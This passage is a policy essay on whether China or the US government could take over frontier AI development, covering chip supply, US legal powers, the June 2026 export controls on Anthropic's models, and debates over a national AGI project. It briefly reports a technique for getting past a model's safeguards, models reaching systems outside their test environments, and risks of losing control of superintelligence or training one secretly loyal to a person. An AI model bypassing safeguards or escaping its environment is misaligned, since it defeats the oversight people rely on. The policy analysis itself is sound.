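A program could use smuggled chips instead. The 145,000 H100s in the example would be about 22% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, so the state would have to divert a large share from companies that are already short of it. In November 2026, Reuters linked delays at Zhipu to its reduced access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Secret diversion to the state could also cause such delays, but a simpler explanation is that the United States had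 been closing off the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rented chips.

US officials also describe China as short of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could legally buy, and was "probably many years behind" in building its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was talking about chips, not models, and was defending export restrictions that his government had tightened four days earlier. The low orders may also reflect Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips.

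Other people who comment on China's chips also have interests. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the PLA would not rely on American chips, but his company wanted to sell more of them in China. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, found hundreds of military requests for American AI hardware and published their findings two days before a congressional committee discussed such controls.

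A hidden program would also need researchers, and if the state took many of the best ones from companies as small as DeepSeek, their competitors would probably notice. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Qian thinks fear of a secret Chinese advantage often comes from mistaking official ambitions for achievements.

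To lead the world, a Chinese program would have to beat American companies as well as Chinese ones. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the program would need a seven-month lead over them to match the best public American model, and perhaps a nine-month lead to match unreleased ones. It could gain some ground by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, but it could not easily surpass the models it learned from this way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, while several Chinese developers deny having relied on distillation.

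The open publication of China's leading models is weaker evidence against a secret program. A government that wanted to keep the best AI for its military would have a reason to stop companies from publishing models that anyone, including the Pentagon, can use. But it might allow publication if it had something better, or if it valued the worldwide spread of Chinese technology more than secrecy.

### What outsiders can know

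Anyone can test a model whose weights are public. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have given the testers a different version from the one it had published. Such tests show only the minimum of what China can do, because a developer may have a stronger model that it has not published.

Outsiders can miss progress even when it happens in the open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that specialists had followed DeepSeek before its R1 model caused a shock in January 2025, but that participants in the wider American debate had not expected its success. CAISI's cutback in publishing seems to affect Chinese models too. In August 2026, a Democratic congressman complained to the Commerce Department that some of CAISI's results on these models no longer appeared (Khanna, 2026).

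Chinese developers have an obvious commercial reason to keep their weights private, though some people would suspect that a developer that stopped publishing them had moved its work inside the state. A company earns little from a model that competitors can run for free, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects that China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. By November 2026 Alibaba was already offering its larger Qwen 4 model only as an online service. American developers kept their best weights private for similar reasons.

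Suppose there is a 5% chance that the state has secretly taken over a developer's best work, and that the developer would stop publishing weights with 90% probability after a takeover and 50% probability for commercial reasons alone. If the developer stopped publishing weights, the probability of a takeover would rise from 5% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and the effect could be even smaller, because a state that wanted to hide a takeover might tell the company to keep publishing its second-best models.

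It would be much more suspicious if a developer stopped selling its best models altogether but kept its researchers and kept acquiring chips. At a listed company such as Z.ai or Alibaba, shareholders would eventually ask what the money was for. A privately held developer like DeepSeek could do the same with far fewer people noticing.

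## How could the US government take over frontier development?

To take control of a developer's best work, the US government needs either the company's consent or legal authority that courts will uphold. The Chinese government could probably do it with a private request. The US government's options range from voluntary commitments to nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Depending on the option, the government could gain control of model weights, staff, computing power, or only the decisions about what a company may build and sell.

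### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steel companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

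Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from an act of Congress to take private property, and that Truman had neither. Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

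- A president who acts with the authorisation of Congress has the greatest power.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the outcome is uncertain and may depend on events.
- A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

Under Youngstown v. Sawyer, the 1952 Supreme Court ruling against Truman's seizure of steel mills, a president's order to seize OpenAI's data centres would probably be unlawful without authorisation from Congress. The ruling restrains presidents rather than Congress, so a statute could make the same seizure lawful. When Truman seized the mills, the Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but his lawyers considered the procedure too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

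The government held the steel mills it seized in 1952 for about eight weeks and could then return them much as they were. Officials who held a developer's weights for that long could copy them, and a judge would struggle to confirm that they had deleted every copy. The government could therefore still have the model after a court struck down the seizure.

### Voluntary commitments and contract terms

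The government needs no legal authority to collect voluntary commitments from companies. The Biden administration collected safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to a copy of the White House fact sheet on Longterm Wiki. The second group included Nvidia, Palantir and IBM.

The Trump administration's version is the two-page White House accord of September 2026, which Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

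1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

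The clause about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The accord gives the government no control over AI development. It creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open that the measures might eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

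Contract terms give the government more influence, and it can set them because it is legally free to choose its suppliers. They can give it access to models and control over some decisions about their use. The obvious precedent is the Pentagon's demand in January 2026 that suppliers permit "any lawful use", and its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk showed how it could penalize a company for refusing. But a company that doesn't need government customers can still refuse.

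### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for civilian technology with military uses. It can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

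On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. A researcher at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

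On Friday 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick immediately barred Anthropic from providing either model abroad or to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Bloomberg called it the government's most significant intervention so far in the operations of an AI company.

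The restriction applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the problem. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

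The company's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter did not exempt Fable 5 in this way.

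The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had also tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Officials had not published their own evidence when they imposed the controls, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's version.

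Anthropic also had to make promises. According to DW, Lutnick's final letter said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Separately, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

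The original order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown explains that one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet his order covered every foreign person. He also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had taken the view in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not one. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls soon afterwards, which made a ruling on the question less likely.

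Even a legally weak order can be effective, because a company may lose more by waiting for a court to rule than by making concessions. When the letter arrived, Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public. Other companies also had reason to be careful. On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were.

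The June controls let the government decide who could access released models, but it did not take over any weights, staff or computing power. If the controls had also covered unreleased models, they could have interfered with development. The America First Policy Institute claims that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. A licence requirement on a model still in training would bar those researchers from working on it, so the company would need the Commerce Department's permission to continue at normal speed.

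### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act let the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. In 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

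A priority order could make a cloud company run a government training job before its commercial work, or make a developer produce a military version of its model. This would shift computing power and some decisions to the government, but the staff would still work for the company. The contract would determine who got the weights.

The act might even let the government monopolize frontier training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could claim so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalizing the companies, without the government owning them. She writes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that experts disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress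 or the courts.

In February 2026, according to Amodei, Pentagon officials threatened to use the act to force Anthropic to remove its limits on military use. They also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei thought the threats were contradictory, because the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk but did not use the act.

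It is unclear who would have won in court. The act's regulations let a supplier refuse an order if it does not supply what was ordered or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a model trained without its limits was a different product. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model and that the company's objections were about policy.

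The act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used this power to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The companies had to report their plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended this mandatory reporting on unreleased models.

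### Secrecy orders on research

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing an invention. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office issues a renewable secrecy order lasting up to a year. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the mid-2020s. The best-known precedent in computing is the 1978 order on George Davida's cipher.

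This power has a large gap for AI because it covers only inventions for which someone seeks a patent. Developers tend to keep their training methods as trade secrets rather than patent them. To stop developers from disclosing these methods, the government would need a contract giving it rights over the research, or a new law like the Atomic Energy Act.

A secrecy order gives the government control over what a company publishes, but the company keeps its weights, staff and chips. A wider secrecy law could still badly disrupt the company. If the law made its main training method a government secret, the company might have to bar everyone without a security clearance from using the method, including most of its foreign researchers.

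### Equity stakes

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had already authorised for chip manufacturing. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest but little control.

A smaller holding can give the government more power if it comes with special rights. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government made its approval conditional on a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in a frontier developer could give the president a veto over training a new model or releasing its weights. The government might also get the share for free if the company needed its approval for something else.

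Puresource News, a little-known site, reported that Trump had expressed interest in meeting AI executives to discuss government stakes in their companies, but this is weak evidence of a plan. An ordinary stake would also cost far more than the government's stake in Intel. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 10% stake would cost about $150 billion at that price.

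### A central project

A central project would combine the country's frontier development into a single national effort. Congress would have to fund it, but the government would not necessarily have to own the companies. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and laboratories, while contractors such as the chemical company DuPont and the University of California ran them. Employees of OpenAI or Google could similarly stay on their company's payroll while working in a government data centre.

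Such a project would move staff, computing power and decisions to the government at once, and probably the weights of new models too. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Without such a board, the officials who wanted the fastest progress might also decide whether it was safe to continue.

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a central project that the public knows of, but it leaves frontier training with the companies.

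### Nationalization and its price

The United States has taken over whole industries before. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. The owners kept their shares, and Congress based their compensation on the railways' earlier profits. The government returned the railways in March 1920. Railway workers mostly kept doing the same jobs, but AI researchers could resign and would have many other job offers. The government can take model weights and data centres, but the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude would prevent it from simply requisitioning civilian workers.

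The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This normally means fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Two Supreme Court cases would be particularly relevant to an AI company:

- During the Second World War the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years. In 1949 the Court held that the government owed the owner something for the loss of its established customers, as well as for the use of the building and machines.
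- In 1984, in a case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government could therefore owe compensation for taking a copy of a model's weights, even if the company still had the original.

Judges would find it hard to price a copy of a model's weights. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and does not stop the company from selling its services. But if the government gave copies to the company's competitors, that could destroy most of the weights' value.

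Buying the whole company would be far more expensive. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026. Five months later it was about $1.5 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent, had passed $4 trillion in January, and OpenAI would probably cost another trillion dollars or so. Buying all three would cost almost as much as the federal government spends in a year, which is about $7 trillion.

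Buying Anthropic would cost about 50 times as much as matching OpenAI's research computing, which would have cost $28 billion at the end of 2025. Much of Anthropic's price reflects the profits investors expect from future customers, and a military program would not need those profits. Buying shares also might not give the government control, because Anthropic's publicly traded shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. The founders hold the rest, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The government would need their agreement or a law that overrode them.

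Regulating a company costs the government much less than taking ownership of it, because the government rarely has to compensate a company for rules that only reduce its profits. The June controls stopped Anthropic from selling its two newest models for more than two weeks, at little direct cost to the government. A rule that left a company's property nearly worthless could still count as a taking and require compensation, but courts seldom find that a rule has had so severe an effect.

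### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversaw the replacement of Claude; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its task is to coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others.

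The Force has 120 days to produce a report, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The White House has not disclosed the Force's budget. By early December the Force did not appear to have published anything.

The Force is probably not a first step towards a classified central project. The announcement gave it no computing power and no authority over companies, and the members other than Clayton mostly bring experience in regulation, procurement and staffing. It also has to consult religious organisations, which makes it an unlikely cover for a secret laboratory. The choice of Clayton is some evidence the other way, because as an intelligence chief he has influence over the intelligence budget, where such a project would be easiest to hide.

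The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the group will organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with each other, and recommend enforcement priorities. It will also write guidance on prosecutions, advise on legislation, and serve as the department's contact point for Clayton's Force. It absorbs an AI task force from January 2026. Much of its attention is on misuse of American AI by foreign states and criminals.

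Prosecutors should notify the task force, at its request, before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case involving AI. The memorandum does not expressly authorize it to approve or block these steps. Still, a central office that hears about every case could encourage or discourage action against particular companies. The task force's leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

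These bodies can coordinate existing powers, but a central project or a lawful nationalization would need approval from Congress. The midterm elections in November made that approval harder for the administration to get. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate what AI companies did during the previous two years.

### What has changed so far

Of the four senses in which a government could have the frontier, its measures up to December 2026 changed access and control the most.

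| Measure | Training | Holding the weights | Access | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | No change | Little change; OpenAI's models run as a cloud service | More for the government, including on classified networks | Some influence over permitted uses |
| June export controls | No change | No change | Everyone outside Anthropic lost the two models for a time | The government decided who could use them and can reimpose limits |
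| Executive Order 14409 | No change | No change | Early access to some models if developers agree | A say in who gets a model early |
| White House accord | No change | No change | None guaranteed to the government | No change; companies run the checks and hire the auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force and Justice Department task force | No change | No change | No change | More coordination, but no new power over what companies build |

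As far as is publicly known, the government has not used a priority order to get a frontier model, put a secrecy order on a frontier developer's main methods, or bought a stake in such a company. It has gained the most control by restricting who could use Anthropic's models, relying on a legal theory that no court had tested.

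## Is a government-run project desirable or likely?

Some people want the US government to run frontier AI development, and others simply expect it to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea widely known in June 2024 with an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. Its main chapter on the subject, *IV. The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at every intellectual task. Aschenbrenner presents this as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also argues that no other option is sane.

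He expects the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, without military force, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. The government might work with the developers as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and cloud companies.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar-sounding proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress for two specific measures: multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order. Neither measure would merge the companies or put officials in charge of them, so the proposal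 was closer to a very large procurement program than to a central project.

### Security against theft

Aschenbrenner's first concern is that China could steal the weights and training methods of an American model, which would make any American lead worthless. He thinks no private company can protect them from a determined state. Adequate protection would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks the need for security almost justifies a government project on its own.

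Harris and Harris claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. The public version of their report is redacted, which makes this hard to check. The weaker claim that the companies were vulnerable has better support. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, and Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company had reached the third. At that level, a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a leading state. Companies may have improved their security since.

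Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, and most estimates from that year still put China's best public models four to nine months behind. This is only weak evidence against him, because a shortage of chips could have held China back even if its spies had succeeded.

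Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, doubt that merging Western AGI projects into one would solve the security problem. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they accept that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

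Whether a single project would protect model weights better than several companies depends on how secure each would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief has a 30% chance per year of stealing the weights from each of three companies with equally good models, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one theft succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a single project would be safer even if its risk were 60%. But if the government helped each company cut its risk to 10%, the combined risk would fall to about 27%, and a single project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that.

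The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help protect AI developers, but merging them into a single project is only one way to do that. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several projects. They say they are not security experts and would change their view if only one project could be protected well.

### Speed against China

The commission's recommendation rests mainly on the fear that China might get AGI first. But in the same report, the commission judged that the United States led in advanced AI models, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. A country might still want to race to protect its lead, but it would have less reason to accept large risks than a country that was behind.

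The recommendation had little support in the rest of the report. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, searched its 800 pages and found no other mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the passage looked like an insertion. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare".

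#### How large a training run could a national project afford?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much faster a national project could go. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They put Apollo's peak at 0.8% of US economic output, twice the share that Levin and Maas used. That would be about $244 billion a year in 2025. The calculation goes as follows:

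1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to computing hardware.
2. One dollar spent on H100 chips buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and this figure improves by 30% a year. The project's chips can therefore perform 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
3. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. At 40% utilisation, about 1.4 × 10²² useful operations per second remain.
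4. Over 100 days, this adds up to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A second estimate, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. That would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips without any extra money would put it roughly one year ahead.

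Berg and Ho calculate that the training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. This is probably the most optimistic part of their estimate. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 27 million actual H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho get a much lower figure by assuming that newer chips do more work per watt and by scaling power down for 40% utilisation, but chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity.

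Berg and Ho do not predict that a government-run project will happen. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that the government's own demand could push up prices. Developers also have to do a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and money can't speed these up much.

The estimate assumed three years of spending from 2025, but no such project was publicly known by early December 2026, so its 2027 date is no longer realistic. Private spending has also caught up with the project's estimated cost of $732 billion over three years, since Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about that much in 2026 alone. A national project's main advantage would now be that it could use several companies' chips for one training run.

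#### How China might respond

More computing power would not necessarily give the United States a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might centralise its own AI development in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could also slow the American project.

If the project did increase its lead, the United States could slow down without falling behind when the systems became dangerous and safety work mattered most. But a government that had justified the project as a race against China might find it politically difficult to pause. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would make the race more intense.

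#### Sabotage

A rival could also try to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI would provoke sabotage. Other states would fear that it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

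Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a state may consider sabotage and still decide against it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard government involvement in AI as unavoidable and do not oppose it. They object to an open bid for dominance, which could provoke sabotage even if a company made it. But a national project whose declared purpose was to beat China would make American intentions clearer to Beijing.

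Better security could make sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if surveillance and cyber defences became very good, a state would have only missile strikes left to deter its rivals. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if security is good enough to stop terrorists but poor enough for states to watch and disrupt each other's projects. Aschenbrenner wants a project that China can neither see into nor hack. If such a project were built, China might have to choose between accepting American dominance and starting a war.

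#### A self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, are also reasons not to race. People who favour a race assume that the first state to get superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and find three dangers:

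- War: a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before it was finished.
- Loss of control: an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. A race leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- Concentrated power: whoever controlled such an AI would have enormous power at home, which could end democracy in the country that won.

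They think a state could avoid the risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. The first case contradicts the assumptions, and they think a project this large would be nearly impossible to hide.

The argument turns on how good it would be to win. Levin and Maas expected a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to victory and races only if it thinks the other will. The numbers in this table are invented and show how good each outcome is for one of the two states:

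| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, in either dilemma | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is always more. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. Inspections that raised each side's confidence in the other could therefore prevent a race, but only in a trust dilemma.

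People who think they could control superintelligence and avoid a war will value winning more, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again. Others may doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage. If they are right, the three dangers would be smaller, but there would also be less need to race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even an AI race that nobody wins would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Such a war could cut off most of the advanced chips a national project would need.

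### Public control of a dangerous technology

Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence any more than a nuclear arsenal. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world at first. He trusts courts, elections and the military's tradition of refusing illegal orders more than AI companies' special boards, which he says failed at their first test. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

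He adds that competing companies may neglect safety, while a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. He is confident that a government would handle this better than a group of startups, but not that it would handle it competently.

#### The argument from the left

The journalist Spencer Ackerman also wants public control, but for different reasons. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to take the AI companies from their owners without compensation. He published the essay partly because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call to rescue the companies with public money. One reader had pointed out that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

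Ackerman argues, without relying on a race with China, that the public must prevail over AI's private owners. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act. He objects that a few untrustworthy rich men control a technology that could destroy jobs or even humanity, that they have inflated a financial bubble, and that their business is becoming part of the national security state. He is unsure whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

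His plan faces serious legal obstacles. The surviving parts of the act do not allow confiscation, and even Congress could not abolish the right to compensation without a constitutional amendment. Using a defence law to seize the companies may also conflict with his aims, because it would bring them closer to the security state, at least at first.

#### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection, which applies to both Aschenbrenner's and Ackerman's proposals, is that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice misconduct, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably be more closely tied to the White House than any of several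 companies. All of this would make it easier for a small group to take over the country.

Congress could impose checks on the project, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them. Competition is a check that does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good. They are very uncertain, but they think it is a mistake to be confident that it would be good.

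Secrecy would also affect whether the public controlled a government project. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials. If the project were a special access program, the president and a few officials would control it in practice.

#### Access to the best models

Access could become concentrated even without a central project. After joining OpenAI, Ball warned in a podcast interview about the administration's plan to test models in secret under the intelligence agencies. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* reports that Ball feared "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated". He thought a government monopoly could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whichever party was in power.

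Ball's employer sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. His warning is about testing and release rather than training, but it would apply even more strongly to a central project, in which the government would own or direct the models and could keep the best ones for itself.

### Intermediate designs

Several proposals try to get the benefits of a central project with less risk. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to carry out frontier training runs in highly secure facilities. It would begin as a pilot and grow if the pilot went well. The remaining frontier projects would then join, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

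Two other institutions would support the allied project. One is an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set safeguards and monitor compliance. The other is an agreement to let only countries that follow these safeguards import the best chips. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American one. But China might see little difference between an American project and an allied one led by the United States, especially if China could join an agreement only after the project was well under way.

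Hadshar and Davidson would limit what a central project may do. It could train base models and test their safety, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would refine them and sell access. Alternatively, companies could continue to train models but would need a central body's approval for significantly more capable ones. To keep the leading company from getting too far ahead, the government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model, though this would create more copies that thieves could steal.

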